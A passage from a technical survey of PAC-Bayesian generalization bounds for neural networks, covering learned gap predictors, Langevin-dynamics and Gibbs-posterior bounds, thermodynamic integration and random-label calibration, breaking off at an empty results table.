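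The density for the learned measure does not include the training error. It gives full weight to every network with the same predicted gap as h_SGD. Untrained networks far outnumber accurate ones, and their gaps are small because they do equally badly on training data and new data. A network drawn exactly from this density would therefore probably be inaccurate. The accuracy in the experiment came from the starting point, which the bound does not take into account.

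The experiment cannot distinguish a good predictor of the gap from a constant. If f were the same for every network, μ would be constant and the bound would be as tight as possible. Suppose that, with this f, SGD fitted 60,000 random labels perfectly. Treating the resulting network as a draw from the posterior would give an upper bound of 0.0002 on a true risk of 0.9. This would not contradict the theorem, because the posterior in this case is the uniform distribution, which would almost never produce that network.

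For the ideal measure, Viallard and colleagues used the SGD solution instead of running SGLD. The bound then sometimes fell below the test error. They say this is expected when the SGD solution has a large gap, because the stated distribution is unlikely to produce such a solution. The same objection applies to the learned measure.

The theorem still holds when the ideal measure uses test data, because μ may depend on an independent second sample. But the bound is then pointless, since someone with 10,000 labelled test images can bound the network's error directly. The first experiment is better evidence, because its μ does favour accurate networks and its SGLD runs did not start from a separately trained solution.

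Other methods handle Z(S) without relying on a single draw. Maurer replaces Z(S) with the prior probability of all hypotheses with similar or lower training error, and *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) keeps an integral over the parameters in the bound.

### Learned predictors of the gap

The idea of learning a complexity measure comes from *Neural Complexity Measures* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2020). They trained a network on many related tasks to predict the generalization gap from the data and the learner's predictions, and added its output to the training loss as a penalty. On regression tasks with ten training points each, predicted and actual gaps were strongly correlated (R² = 0.96). On CIFAR-10 image classification, the penalty raised accuracy from 79.8% to 81.2%.

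Their bound gives the measure f its usual role. In the slightly sharper form that Viallard and colleagues prove, it compares f with the actual gaps of N reference hypotheses, each trained on its own independent sample. Let r be the share of these whose gap exceeds f by more than ε. With probability at least 1−δ over the reference hypotheses, a new hypothesis satisfies

|L(h) − L̂(h,S)| ≤ f(h,S) + ε

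with probability at least 1 − r − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)). A more accurate f lowers r, so this bound does reward good prediction.

Nobody can compute the confidence level, because r depends on the unknown true risks of the reference hypotheses. Even if those risks were known, 1,000 reference hypotheses with no failures would guarantee a confidence of only about 96% at δ = 0.05. The 5,000 runs of the later experiment could not serve as references, because they reused one data set. The 2024 theorem has a known confidence level, but it requires exact sampling, and its bound does not become tighter when f is more accurate.

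Later work on predicting a network's accuracy has focused on the predictor's input. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) covers the wider field of models that take other networks' weights as data. Many weight vectors represent the same function. In the network from the MNIST experiments, reordering the channels of the three hidden layers gives about 5 × 10¹⁹ equivalent versions, and a plain predictor may predict a different gap for each. Architectures that ignore the order of neurons solve this problem. However, *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026) proves that they cannot approximate every order-independent quantity without a further assumption on the weights. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) studies an alternative in which the predictor uses only the network's outputs on a limited number of inputs, much as Lee and colleagues did.

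### Weight norms as measures

Norms have a related weakness. With leaky ReLU activations, doubling one layer's weights and biases and halving the next layer's weights leaves every prediction unchanged but usually changes the sum of squared weights. Viallard and colleagues conclude that such a norm cannot be a good proxy for the gap, even if the two are correlated among networks trained in the usual way.

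The path norm is unaffected by this kind of rescaling, but it is unreliable because it can vary greatly with the optimiser and learning rate. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a 50-layer ResNet on FashionMNIST with different settings of both. For small training sets, the path norm was around 100,000 with momentum SGD, around 0.1 with Adam at the same learning rate, and at least 100,000 with Adam at a tenth of that rate. The test error barely changed. In the 2024 theorem, multiplying f by a million has the same effect as multiplying α by a million, so no α chosen in advance would suit all three runs.

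Zhang and Louis favour a measure of functions instead of weights, based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training set. It correctly ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 by difficulty, whereas a common PAC-Bayesian measure based on weights gave nearly the same values for all three. But they calculate it with a Gaussian-process approximation, which cannot capture how training changes the features a network uses.

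Another line of work derives the measure from the path of training. *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025) bounds the largest gap among all the weight settings visited, using the fractal dimension or topology of that set, and a lower dimension gives a smaller bound. These bounds avoid the mutual-information terms that made earlier versions impossible to compute, but they require the algorithm to be stable. In the fractal version, which *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* credits to Tuci and colleagues (2026), the main term is proportional to the cube root of a stability constant. Even if that constant were 1/n, with n = 60,000 examples, losses of at most 1, a dimension of 1 and a covering radius of 0.01, the main term would be 0.27.

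## Training by Langevin dynamics and other Markov processes

The bounds for a Gibbs posterior hold for exact draws from it, but nobody can tell when a run of SGLD has come close enough to it. Another approach is to bound how far the distribution of the weights is from the prior at a given moment in training, whether or not the run has converged. Most bounds of this kind grow with training time, with the size of the network or exponentially with β. A short argument from 2025 avoids all three for an idealised form of SGLD. It treats training as a Markov process, in which the next weights depend only on the current weights and fresh randomness.

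### Langevin dynamics in continuous time

Continuous Langevin dynamics is the limit of SGLD when the step size tends to zero and every step uses the full gradient. Let U(h) be the training loss that the algorithm minimises on the sample. It may be cross-entropy even if the empirical risk L̂ counts errors. With a Gaussian prior π of width σ, the weights follow the equation

dh_t = −[∇U(h_t) + h_t/(βσ²)] dt + √(2/β) dB_t

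where B_t is Brownian motion, the continuous counterpart of adding independent Gaussian noise at every step.

A distribution is stationary if weights drawn from it have the same distribution after further training. To find it here, write p for the density of the weights and V(h) for U(h) + ‖h‖²/(2βσ²). The gradient produces a flow of probability −p∇V towards low values of V, and the noise produces a flow −∇p/β that spreads probability out. The two cancel everywhere if ∇ln p = −β∇V, which gives

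p(h) ∝ exp(−βU(h)) · exp(−‖h‖²/(2σ²))

The second factor is the prior density, so the stationary distribution is the Gibbs posterior G_β with U as its loss. The same holds for a uniform prior on a box in weight space if the process reflects at the boundary.

### Bounds that add up over training

A step of size η with gradient g produces a Gaussian with variance 2η/β in each direction. A step that adds the same noise but ignores the data produces a Gaussian with the same variance, centred ηg away, so the KL divergence between the two is βη‖g‖²/4. These divergences add up over a run. With β = 1,000 and an average squared gradient norm of 0.01, the total is 250 after 10,000 steps of size 0.01 and 2,500 after 100,000 steps. This total is the divergence between distributions over entire paths. A bound for the final network needs only the divergence between the distributions of the final weights,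 which can be much smaller.

Mou and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning*, gave a bound based on stability and a PAC-Bayesian bound that sums the squared lengths of the gradients. With regularisation, older gradients count less in the second bound. Negrea and colleagues (2019) defined the prior using random subsets of the training data. Such a prior can predict much of each gradient, and their bound sums gradient variances instead of squared lengths.

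Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017), in *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, instead bounded the distance between the output of SGLD and the Gibbs posterior. Farghly and Rebeschini (2021) later gave bounds that stop growing with time, in *Time-independent Generalization Bounds for SGLD in Non-convex Settings*, as did Futami and Fujisawa (2023), in *Time-Independent Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD*.

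The table gives the rates of these bounds, without constants, as Dupuis, Viallard and colleagues list them in *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory* (2024). τ is the total training time (the number of steps times η), b is the batch size, and G is the largest possible gradient of the loss on one example. Where a bound requires a limit on the loss, that limit is 1.

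| Analysis | Order of the bound on the gap | Where it becomes large |
|---|---|---|
| Raginsky and colleagues | discretisation error + 1/n + exp(−τ/c) | short runs, since c can be exponential in the number of weights |
| Mou and colleagues, stability | G√(βτ)/n | long runs |
| Mou and colleagues, PAC-Bayes | √( (β/n) Σ η‖g‖² ), older steps discounted | large gradients |
| Negrea and colleagues | √( (β/(bn)) Σ η Var(g) ) | long runs, noisy gradients |
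| Farghly and Rebeschini | min(1,τ) · (√η + 1/(n√η)) | many weights, large β |
| Futami and Fujisawa | √( min(1,τ)/n ) | large β |

With 10,000 examples, β = 1,000 and G = 10, the stability bound of Mou and colleagues reaches 1 at a training time of about 1,000, or 100,000 steps of size 0.01. The last two bounds avoid this growth because the influence of earlier steps gradually fades. But this can be extremely slow, since the noise has to carry the weights over barriers in the loss. *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics* (Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that the constant in the bound of Futami and Fujisawa contains a factor of exp(8βC), where C is an upper limit on the loss. At β = 1,000 and C = 1, this factor is exp(8000), which is too large for any realistic amount of data to offset.

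### Divergence from a stationary distribution never increases

Let ν_t be the distribution of the weights at time t, and let G be any stationary distribution of the process. Harel and colleagues rely only on the claim that KL(ν_t,G) never increases, so they do not need to know how fast the process mixes.

To prove it, take two runs of the same process on the same sample, one starting from ν_t and the other from G. For each run, record the weights now and the weights a time s later. Both runs follow the same transition rule, so the density ratio of the two recorded pairs depends only on their first elements, and the divergence between the pairs is exactly KL(ν_t,G). Discarding the first element removes information that could distinguish the runs, so it cannot increase the divergence. The second element has distribution ν_{t+s} in one run and still G in the other, since G is stationary. Therefore

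KL(ν_{t+s},G) ≤ KL(ν_t,G)

If G is uniform, this is the second law of thermodynamics, that entropy never decreases. Thomas Cover pointed out the general version, which holds even if the process never converges to G.

A PAC-Bayesian bound, however, needs the divergence from the prior and not from G. The log density ratio of G_β to the prior is −βU(h) − ln Z, where Z is the normaliser, so

KL(ν_t,π) = KL(ν_t,G_β) − β E_{h∼ν_t} U(h) − ln Z

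Suppose that training starts from the prior, so ν_0 = π. By the monotonicity just proved,

KL(ν_t,G_β) ≤ KL(π,G_β) = β E_{h∼π} U(h) + ln Z

When we substitute this into the first equation, the two terms in ln Z cancel. For a nonnegative training loss,

KL(ν_t,π) ≤ β [ E_{h∼π} U(h) − E_{h∼ν_t} U(h) ] ≤ β E_{h∼π} U(h)

Throughout training, the divergence from the prior is therefore at most β times the mean initial loss. This bound has no term for the training time, the number of weights or the gradient.

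For example, take two hypotheses with equal prior weight and training losses of 0.1 and 0.5, and let β = 5. The Gibbs posterior gives them weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and its divergence from the prior is 0.33. The bound that subtracts the final loss gives 0.76, and the simpler one gives 1.5. At the Gibbs posterior, the first bound equals KL(G_β,π) + KL(π,G_β), which also appears in the bound of Viallard and colleagues with a second draw from the prior. Their bound requires an exact draw from the Gibbs posterior, while the first bound also holds for a run that is far from converging.

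Raginsky and colleagues had already bounded the initial divergence KL(π,G_β) in a similar way. They then used the speed of convergence to extend the bound to later times, and this step introduced the exponential dependence on dimension.

### The resulting bound

Inserting the divergence into the square-root bound gives, with probability at least 1−δ over the sample,

L(ν_t) ≤ L̂(ν_t,S) + √( [β E_{h∼π} U(h) + ln(2√n/δ)] / (2n) )

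With n = 10,000, β = 1,000, a mean initial loss of 0.7 and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 700 + 8.3 and the bound on the gap is 0.188. Harel and colleagues use ln(1/δ) as the confidence term, which gives 0.187. Unlike the version with ln(2√n/δ), theirs requires an upper limit on the mean initial loss that does not depend on the sample, because their derivation optimises a parameter that must be fixed in advance.

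The binary KL bound is tighter than the square-root bound when training error is low. If the average training error is 0.02, the square-root bound limits the true risk to 0.208, and the binary KL bound limits it to 0.121. At zero training error, the binary KL bound limits the true risk to 0.068.

The mean initial loss is easy to estimate from random networks, so the bound can be calculated before training starts. This loss is usually moderate. A binary classifier that gives both classes equal probability has a cross-entropy of ln 2, or 0.69. With ten classes this becomes 2.3, which raises the bound on the gap in the example to 0.34.

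For a Gibbs posterior at the same n and β, the log-density method gave a bound of 0.101 on the gap, about half the new bound. That method requires a training loss between 0 and 1 and an exact draw from the posterior. The new bound also covers unconverged runs and unbounded training losses.

A guarantee for a single run needs the largest log density ratio instead of the average. The largest ratio also never increases, because the density ratio of ν_{t+s} to G at any point is an average of the density ratios of ν_t to G. The bound then uses the largest possible initial loss instead of the mean initial loss. This maximum is infinite for cross-entropy with Gaussian initial weights, so the loss must be capped. With a cap of 4, the single-draw bound in the example is 0.45.

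### The conditions

The initial distribution has to match the regularisation. If the weights start from a different distribution ν_0, the bound contains the additional term KL(ν_0,π), which grows with the number of weights. For a million weights whose initial width is 10% smaller than the prior's, this term is about 10,400, which makes the bound useless for 10,000 examples. The same mismatch in a small layer of a thousand weights is acceptable because it adds only about 10.

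A bound that holds at all times also requires some regularisation or a bounded domain. Harel and colleagues point out that without either, a sufficiently flexible model would probably fit random labels at some point, and its gap would then be large. The required pull towards zero is weak, however. Its coefficient is 1/(βσ²), and standard initialisation makes 1/σ² proportional to the width of the layer, so the coefficient for a layer of width 256 is about 0.004 at β = 60,000. Harel and colleagues found no significant effect of such a pull at practical timescales. They also proved that restricting the weights to a similarly small box does not prevent memorisation, because networks of constant depth with a number of weights proportional to m can still fit any labelling of m suitable points.

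A stationary distribution G close to the prior π would not be enough. Suppose that π is uniform over two equal regions, A and B. From A, the process jumps to a hypothesis that memorises the sample, and from there to a random point of B, where it stays. G is then uniform over B, so its divergence from π is only ln 2, but after one step half of the runs have memorised the sample. Harel and colleagues use a counterexample of this kind to show that the reverse divergence, KL(π,G), must also be finite. Here it is infinite because G gives no weight to A. For a Gibbs posterior with a finite mean initial loss, it is always finite.

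The theorem for general Markov processes covers discrete steps too, but it requires an explicit stationary distribution. The stationary distribution of SGLD with a fixed step size is only approximately the Gibbs posterior, and bounds on the approximation error tend to depend on the number of weights. Adding an accept-or-reject step, as in the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, would make the Gibbs posterior exactly stationary. Ordinary SGD fits the theory less well. Its minibatch noise differs between directions and may be absent in many of them, so the weights could concentrate on a lower-dimensional surface, and the divergence of their distribution from the prior may then be infinite.

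Finally, the bound is informative only if β is at most of order n. At β = n and a mean initial loss of 0.7, it limits the gap to 0.59. Whether a network can learn with so much noise depends on the problem. For linear regression with d Gaussian inputs, Harel and colleagues calculate that the noise adds about d/(2β) to the training loss. This addition is small when β is much larger than d, and the bound is small when β is much smaller than n, so both can be small only if there are many more examples than weights.

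### Experiments with SGLD

Harel and colleagues trained networks with SGLD on two-class versions of MNIST, FashionMNIST and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. For MNIST they used four hidden layers and 60 epochs. The table gives the networks' average errors and their bound on the gap, which holds with 99% confidence. The last column uses the same numbers in the binary KL bound. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5.

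| β | Training error | Test error | Bound on gap | Limit on true risk, square-root | Limit on true risk, binary KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03n | 0.107 | 0.116 | 0.105 | 0.212 | 0.183 |
| 0.15n | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.234 | 0.283 | 0.215 |
| 0.4n | 0.028 | 0.036 | 0.381 | 0.409 | 0.329 |
| 0.7n | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.504 | 0.525 | 0.453 |
| n | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.603 | 0.619 | 0.557 |
| no noise | 0.000 | 0.023 | above 1 | vacuous | vacuous |

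The measured gap at β = 0.4n was 0.008, about a fiftieth of the bound. Results on the other two data sets were similar. On FashionMNIST at β = 0.15n, the test error was 0.080 and the square-root limit was 0.338. The lowest limit on SVHN was 0.134, for a network with a test error of 0.103. Strictly, these limits apply to continuous Langevin dynamics, not to the SGLD runs that produced the errors.

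The bound is loose partly because, like the earlier bounds for Gibbs posteriors, it cannot distinguish true labels from random ones, in this case because both have almost the same mean initial loss. At β = 0.15n, the bound implies that a network trained on random labels would have an average training error of at least 0.27. Maurer and colleagues later sharpened the bound for large β by using the training losses on the observed sample.

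Harel and colleagues suggest that noise helps by keeping the training error high when the task is unlearnable, so a low training error is less likely to be misleading. They do not conclude that noise improves accuracy. On MNIST, the test error was lowest without noise. On FashionMNIST, adding noise at β = n left the test error at 0.068 and reduced the generalisation gap from 0.043 to 0.015. In a synthetic task whose label was the parity of three out of 70 input bits, networks overfitted once β reached n² and generalised better when β was between 1.5n and 12n. Harel and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are still not very tight at useful noise levels.

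### Gradient descent from a random start

Without noise, β is infinite and the bound of Harel and colleagues is vacuous. But the weights can still have a density, because they start from a random point. *Generalisation under gradient descent via deterministic PAC-Bayes* (Clerico and colleagues, 2022) follows this density during training and uses the single-draw form of the general inequality.

In continuous time, gradient descent moves a hypothesis h with velocity −∇U(h). Where the loss curves upwards, nearby runs draw together and the density around them rises. The logarithm of the density grows at a rate equal to the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the second derivatives of U in all directions. For a run from h_0 to h_t, with π as the prior density,

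ln (dν_t/dπ)(h_t) = ln π(h_0) − ln π(h_t) + ∫₀ᵗ tr ∇²U(h_s) ds

The right side depends only on the actual run, but the integral keeps growing near a minimum, where the curvature is positive and runs keep converging. With an average trace of 100, it reaches 10,000 after a training time of 100. With 10,000 examples, the binary KL bound then guarantees only that the true risk is at most 0.63, even if the training error is zero and the prior terms cancel. Maurer and colleagues note that the bound of Clerico and colleagues increases with training time and is useful only over a finite period. In Langevin dynamics, the noise counteracts the contraction and keeps the density from growing indefinitely.

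### Bounds for a whole trajectory

Practitioners often look at a run before deciding when to stop it. The averaged bound of Harel and colleagues holds for all posteriors at once, so the stopping time can depend on the sample. It does not cover a rule that depends on the individual run, such as stopping when the run's training error is lowest. If the choice is among a few saved checkpoints, it is enough to take a union bound over them using the single-draw form of the bound, and 100 checkpoints add 4.6 to the numerator. The bound of Dupuis and colleagues covers all the weights a run visits.

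They use the extension of the general inequality mentioned earlier, with a prior π and a posterior ρ_S over sets W of hypotheses. The obvious choice of F is a multiple of the largest gap in W, but its exponential moment is an average over sets drawn from the prior. The resulting bound would depend on the complexity of those sets and not of the set that training produced. Dupuis and colleagues therefore subtract the complexity inside F:

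F(W,S) = λ [ sup_{h∈W} (L(h) − L̂(h,S)) − 2 Rad_S(W) ]

Rad_S(W) is the Rademacher complexity of W on the sample. For a set drawn from the prior, W is independent of S. A classical result then states that the largest gap is on average at most twice the Rademacher complexity, so F has a mean of at most zero. If losses lie between 0 and 1, replacing one example changes the bracket by at most 3/n. By the result behind McDiarmid's inequality, ln ξ ≤ 9λ²/(8n), and with probability at least 1−δ over the sample and the run,

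sup_{h∈W} (L(h) − L̂(h,S)) ≤ 2 Rad_S(W) + [ ln (dρ_S/dπ)(W) + ln(1/δ) ]/λ + 9λ/(8n)

The averaged form replaces the log density ratio with KL(ρ_S,π). For Langevin dynamics, a suitable prior is the distribution of runs that have the same noise but ignore the data. The divergence is then at most the sum of βη‖g‖²/4 over the steps. In the earlier example, this total was 250 after 10,000 steps and 2,500 after 100,000. With 60,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the bound on the average largest gap is 0.17 after 10,000 steps and 0.47 after 100,000. The Rademacher term contributes at most 0.04 to either figure, so nearly all of the growth comes from the divergence.

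Some growth with time is unavoidable here because, as Harel and colleagues observe, a process that keeps mixing becomes more and more likely to reach weights with a large gap. Their bound does not grow with time because it concerns the weights at a single moment.

According to Leroux and colleagues, Andreeva and colleagues (2024) later replaced the number of points the trajectory visits with measures of how spread out those points are. One measure, the lifetime sum, adds up the edge lengths of the shortest tree connecting the points, with each length raised to a power α between 0 and 1. A run that stays in a tight cluster has a small lifetime sum even if it visits many points. Another measure, positive magnitude, is roughly the number of points that remain distinct at a chosen scale.

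If the trajectory is independent of the sample, the lifetime-sum bound is 0.06 at 95% confidence for a tree of total length 10, α = 1, 60,000 examples, and a loss that lies between 0 and 1 and changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. But the bound also contains the exact max-information between the trajectory and the sample, the strict version of the quantity used for private priors. If this is 1,000, the bound rises to 0.32. Leroux and colleagues write that the max-information can be controlled analytically for continuous Langevin dynamics, but that no usable limit on it is known for optimisers used in practice, such as SGD and Adam.

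Tuci and colleagues (2026) also give a stability-based bound that uses the lifetime sum and has no information term. It holds only on average over samples. With a stability constant of 1/n, this bound is also 0.32 in the example, and it would still be 0.10 even if all the points of the trajectory coincided.

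## The Gibbs posterior at low temperature

When β is well above n, a Gibbs posterior can fit even random labels, and the bounds for Gibbs posteriors given so far become vacuous. Maurer and colleagues trained networks on 8,000 examples with β up to 64,000, and at that highest value their fully connected networks fitted random binary labels with a training error of about 0.1 or less. The earlier bounds are almost the same for true and random labels, so they cannot explain why only the true labels lead to good predictions. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) raises a similar objection to bounds based on Rademacher complexity, which depend on the distribution of the inputs but not on how complex the target function is. Maurer and colleagues make their bound depend on the labels by using the training losses of Gibbs posteriors at higher temperatures.

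### The log density as an area

Let Z_γ be the normaliser of the Gibbs posterior at inverse temperature γ, and g(γ) its average training loss:

Z_γ = E_{h∼π} exp(−γL̂(h,S)) and g(γ) = E_{h∼G_γ} L̂(h,S)

Differentiating the logarithm of the normaliser gives

d/dγ (−ln Z_γ) = E_{h∼π}[ L̂(h,S) exp(−γL̂(h,S)) ] / Z_γ = g(γ)

Since Z_0 = 1, −ln Z_β is the area under the curve g between 0 and β. The log density ratio of the Gibbs posterior to the prior is −βL̂(h,S) − ln Z_β, and therefore

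ln (dG_β/dπ)(h) = ∫₀^β [ g(γ) − L̂(h,S) ] dγ

Averaging over the Gibbs posterior gives the KL divergence:

KL(G_β,π) = ∫₀^β [ g(γ) − g(β) ] dγ

This is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at its final height. The slope of g at γ is minus the variance of the training loss under G_γ, so the curve never rises.

The earlier example had two hypotheses with equal prior weight, training losses of 0.1 and 0.5, and β = 5. The curve falls from 0.30 at γ = 0 to 0.148 at γ = 5, and the area under it is 1.07. Subtracting the rectangle's area, 5 × 0.148 = 0.74, leaves 0.33, the divergence found before.

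Physicists call the identity thermodynamic integration. *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Ujváry, Flamich and colleagues, 2023) used it to estimate the divergence of a Gibbs posterior. Maurer and colleagues, who had believed that work on generalisation had overlooked the identity, learned of this earlier use only after submitting their paper.

### The bound at zero training error

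Substituting the area for the log density ratio in the general inequality gives a bound for every β. Suppose that a hypothesis drawn from G_β has a training loss of zero, and let A be the area under the curve. The log density ratio is then exactly A. With F = n·kl, Maurer and colleagues obtain, with probability at least 1−δ over the sample and the draw,

L(h) ≤ 2[ A + ln(2√n/δ) ]/n

With n = 8,000, A = 400 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 8.2 and the bound is about 0.10. The factor of 2 comes from a simplified inversion of the binary KL; exact inversion gives a bound of 0.050.

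β does not appear in this formula except through the area. If the training loss is already close to zero, increasing β further adds little to A. A single-draw guarantee requires choosing β in advance, but a union bound over nine values adds only 2.2 to the sum in brackets.

As β tends to infinity, Z_β falls towards the prior probability of all hypotheses with zero training loss. If that probability is positive, the area under the whole curve is minus its logarithm. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) used the corresponding bound for a learner that samples from the functions that fit the data perfectly, in proportion to their prior weights. A total area of 400 corresponds to a prior probability of about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, which is far larger than the chance of guessing 8,000 coin flips correctly, about 10⁻²⁴⁰⁸.

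### Why training errors at high temperature matter

The comparison with coin flips explains why the area differs between true and random labels. Take the 0–1 loss and suppose every label is a fair coin flip. Any hypothesis fixed in advance then gets each training label wrong with probability one half, whatever the network. Averaging over samples gives

E_S Z_β = ( (1 + e^{−β/n})/2 )ⁿ

By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1−δ, the area satisfies

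−ln Z_β ≥ n ln( 2/(1 + e^{−β/n}) ) − ln(1/δ)

With 8,000 examples, β = 64,000 and δ = 0.05, the area on random labels is at least about 5,540 for any architecture and prior. If the network fits all the random labels, the bound on its true risk is then at least 0.50, which is the true risk of any classifier on random labels.

The difference between random and true labels appears at much smaller β. At β = 1,000, the same formula requires an area of at least 481 for random labels, so the average training error between γ = 0 and γ = 1,000 must be at least 0.48. On the true labels of a two-class version of MNIST, Maurer and colleagues found that the training error fell from 0.5 to 0.17 at β = 500 and to 0.1 at β = 1,000. A rapid fall in training error while the noise is still strong means that hypotheses fitting the labels well are relatively common under the prior, which is almost never true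 for random labels. At β = 64,000, training errors may be low for both kinds of labels, but the areas still differ.

But the rest of the curve also contributes. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models whose weights the data do not determine uniquely, describes how −ln Z_β grows. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* explains that the growth is logarithmic. In a regular model, the coefficient is half the number of weights. It can be much smaller if many directions in weight space leave the predictions unchanged. For example, a model that uses only the product of two weights has a coefficient of 1/2 instead of 1.

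If the coefficient is c and the lowest training loss is zero, g(γ) is approximately c/γ for large γ, so each doubling of β adds about c ln 2 to the area. Suppose the mean loss is 0.1 at γ = 1,000 and falls as 100/γ after that. The six doublings of β from 1,000 to 64,000 then add 416 to the area, which is similar to the area below γ = 1,000. For a regular model with 392,500 weights, the size of the smallest fully connected network in the experiments, each doubling would eventually add 136,000, which is far too much for a useful bound with 8,000 examples. The bound can therefore be useful at very low temperatures only if such networks are far from regular or β is too small for the asymptotic formula to apply.

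### Before training reaches the Gibbs posterior

The identity also sharpens the bound for Markov processes. Let ν_t be the distribution of the weights at time t, starting from the prior, and let θ_t be the share of the initial divergence from G_β that remains:

θ_t = KL(ν_t,G_β) / KL(π,G_β)

Harel and colleagues use only the fact that this share never exceeds 1. Keeping it in the calculation gives, for a nonnegative training loss,

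KL(ν_t,π) ≤ θ_t · β E_{h∼π} L̂(h,S) + (1 − θ_t) ∫₀^β g(γ) dγ

At the start of training, θ_t = 1 and the right side is β times the mean initial loss, as in the earlier bound. This is the area of a rectangle with width β and height equal to the curve's initial value. As training approaches the Gibbs posterior, the right side approaches the area under the curve.

At β = 64,000 and a mean initial loss of 0.5, the rectangle has an area of 32,000, so training has to get very close to the Gibbs posterior for the bound to be small. Suppose the area under the curve is 400 and the training error is zero, with 8,000 examples and δ = 0.05. The binary KL bound on the true risk is then 0.36 if a tenth of the initial divergence remains, and 0.087 if a hundredth remains.

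For continuous Langevin dynamics, θ_t is at most exp(−2αt/β), where α is the constant in a log-Sobolev inequality. A larger α means faster convergence to the stationary distribution. A Gaussian prior and a bounded loss ensure that α is positive, but for losses between 0 and 1 the standard lower bound on α shrinks in proportion to exp(−β). The sharper bound is always at least as good as the earlier one, but at low temperature the theory doesn't guarantee a large improvement within a practical training time.

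### Errors from the temperature grid and from sampling

Nobody can measure g at every temperature, so Maurer and colleagues use a grid 0 = β₀ < β₁ < … < β_K = β and add up rectangles:

Γ = Σ_{k=1}^{K} (β_k − β_{k−1}) g(β_{k−1})

Each rectangle's height is the curve's value at the left end of its interval. Because the curve never rises, Γ is at least as large as the true area, so a coarse grid makes the bound looser but keeps it valid. Where g falls as c/γ, a grid whose points double at each step overestimates the area by 44%.

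Ujváry and colleagues instead average the two ends of each interval. They argue that g is convex, which would make this trapezium rule an upper bound too, but in their proof they miss a sign change when multiplying an inequality by a negative number. The second derivative of g is the third central moment of the training loss, which is negative when most of the weight is on bad hypotheses and a little is on good ones. For example, if 99% of the prior weight is on hypotheses with a loss of 1 and the rest is on hypotheses with a loss of 0, the area under g up to β = 4.6 is 3.91, but a single trapezium gives 3.42.

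Approximate sampling causes two further errors. If the distribution sampled at β_k has divergence K_k from the Gibbs posterior there, and losses lie between 0 and 1, the estimated area can be too small by at most

Σ_{k=1}^{K} (β_k − β_{k−1}) √(K_{k−1}/2)

At low temperature, a small error is guaranteed only if the divergences are very small. At β = 64,000, a divergence of 0.01 at every grid point allows an error of about 4,500. To guarantee an error below 100, each divergence would have to be below about 0.000005. The error is harmless if the sampled networks have a higher average loss than the exact Gibbs posterior, because the estimated area is then too large. Maurer and colleagues consider this plausible, since they start from the prior and always saw the loss decrease during training.

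The sampled distribution ν at the final β also differs from G_β, which adds KL(ν,G_β) to the bound on the average risk. For a single draw, the added term is the largest log density ratio, and Maurer and colleagues know of no useful upper bound on it. Their alternative for bounded losses requires KL(ν,G_β) to be exponentially small in n.

Known convergence results limit these divergences only for very small steps. Maurer and colleagues adapt a theorem by Santosh Vempala and Andre Wibisono to Langevin updates that use the full gradient. After a long run with step size η, the remaining divergence is at most about 8ηdβR²/α, where d is the number of weights and R limits the curvature of the training loss. To tell β apart from 2β, this divergence should be below β g(β), which requires

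8ηdR²/α < g(β) ≤ 1

With 392,500 weights and both R and α optimistically set to 1, η must be below 3 × 10⁻⁷. The experiments used step sizes of 0.01 or 0.005. At η = 0.01 and β = 64,000, the theorem only bounds the divergence by about two billion.

### Calibration against random labels

The theoretical error terms are unusable, so Maurer and colleagues replace them with a correction based on random labels. They randomise the training labels, run the same algorithm at the same temperatures, and estimate the area Ā the same way they estimate A for the true labels. Both estimates subtract β times the final average loss, as in the formula for the KL divergence.

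In a two-class problem, the true error on random labels is one half. They choose the smallest factor r for which the bound computed from rĀ is at least 1/2 at every β on the grid. For the true labels, they then use rA in place of the unknown divergence:

kl( L̂(ν,S), L(ν) ) ≤ [ rA + ln(2√n/δ) ]/n

Here the risks count errors, while the areas come from the loss used in training. The procedure needs no test data.

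The method assumes that the real divergences for true and random labels have the same ratio as the estimated areas, A/Ā. Maurer and colleagues sketch an argument for this in Bayesian linear regression with squared loss and a Gaussian prior. The part of the divergence that depends on the labels stays constant as β grows, while the rest grows logarithmically, so both ratios tend to 1. This supports the assumption only in a limit where true and random labels have nearly the same divergence, whereas the method is useful because their areas differ.

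The procedure also requires the PAC-Bayesian bound to be tight on random labels, as Maurer and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem implies only that the divergence on random labels is large enough to allow a true error of one half. So rĀ is a lower limit on that divergence at the temperature that determines r, but a valid bound requires an upper limit.

All the reported calibration factors are below 1, so calibration lowered the bound every time. The uncorrected area can be too large for legitimate reasons, such as the coarse grid and the extra noise from large steps. But with exact sampling, the uncorrected bound would already be valid, and multiplying the area by r < 1 would remove its guarantee. With approximate sampling, the theorem adds the term KL(ν,G_β), which calibration does not estimate separately.

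### Results on two-class tasks

The main experiments separated the digits 0–4 from 5–9 on MNIST and animals from vehicles on CIFAR-10. Each used 8,000 training examples, a Gaussian prior of width 5 and SGLD with batches of 100. The values of β were 0, 500 and 1,000, followed by doublings up to 64,000. The loss was a bounded cross-entropy. At each temperature, training ran for at least 4,000 steps and stopped once a slow running average of the loss no longer fell.

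The table gives the results for fully connected networks and for two standard convolutional networks, LeNet-5 and VGG-16. The nominal confidence is 99%.

| Data and network | Factor r | Bound at β = 1,000 | Bound at β = 64,000 | Test error at β = 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
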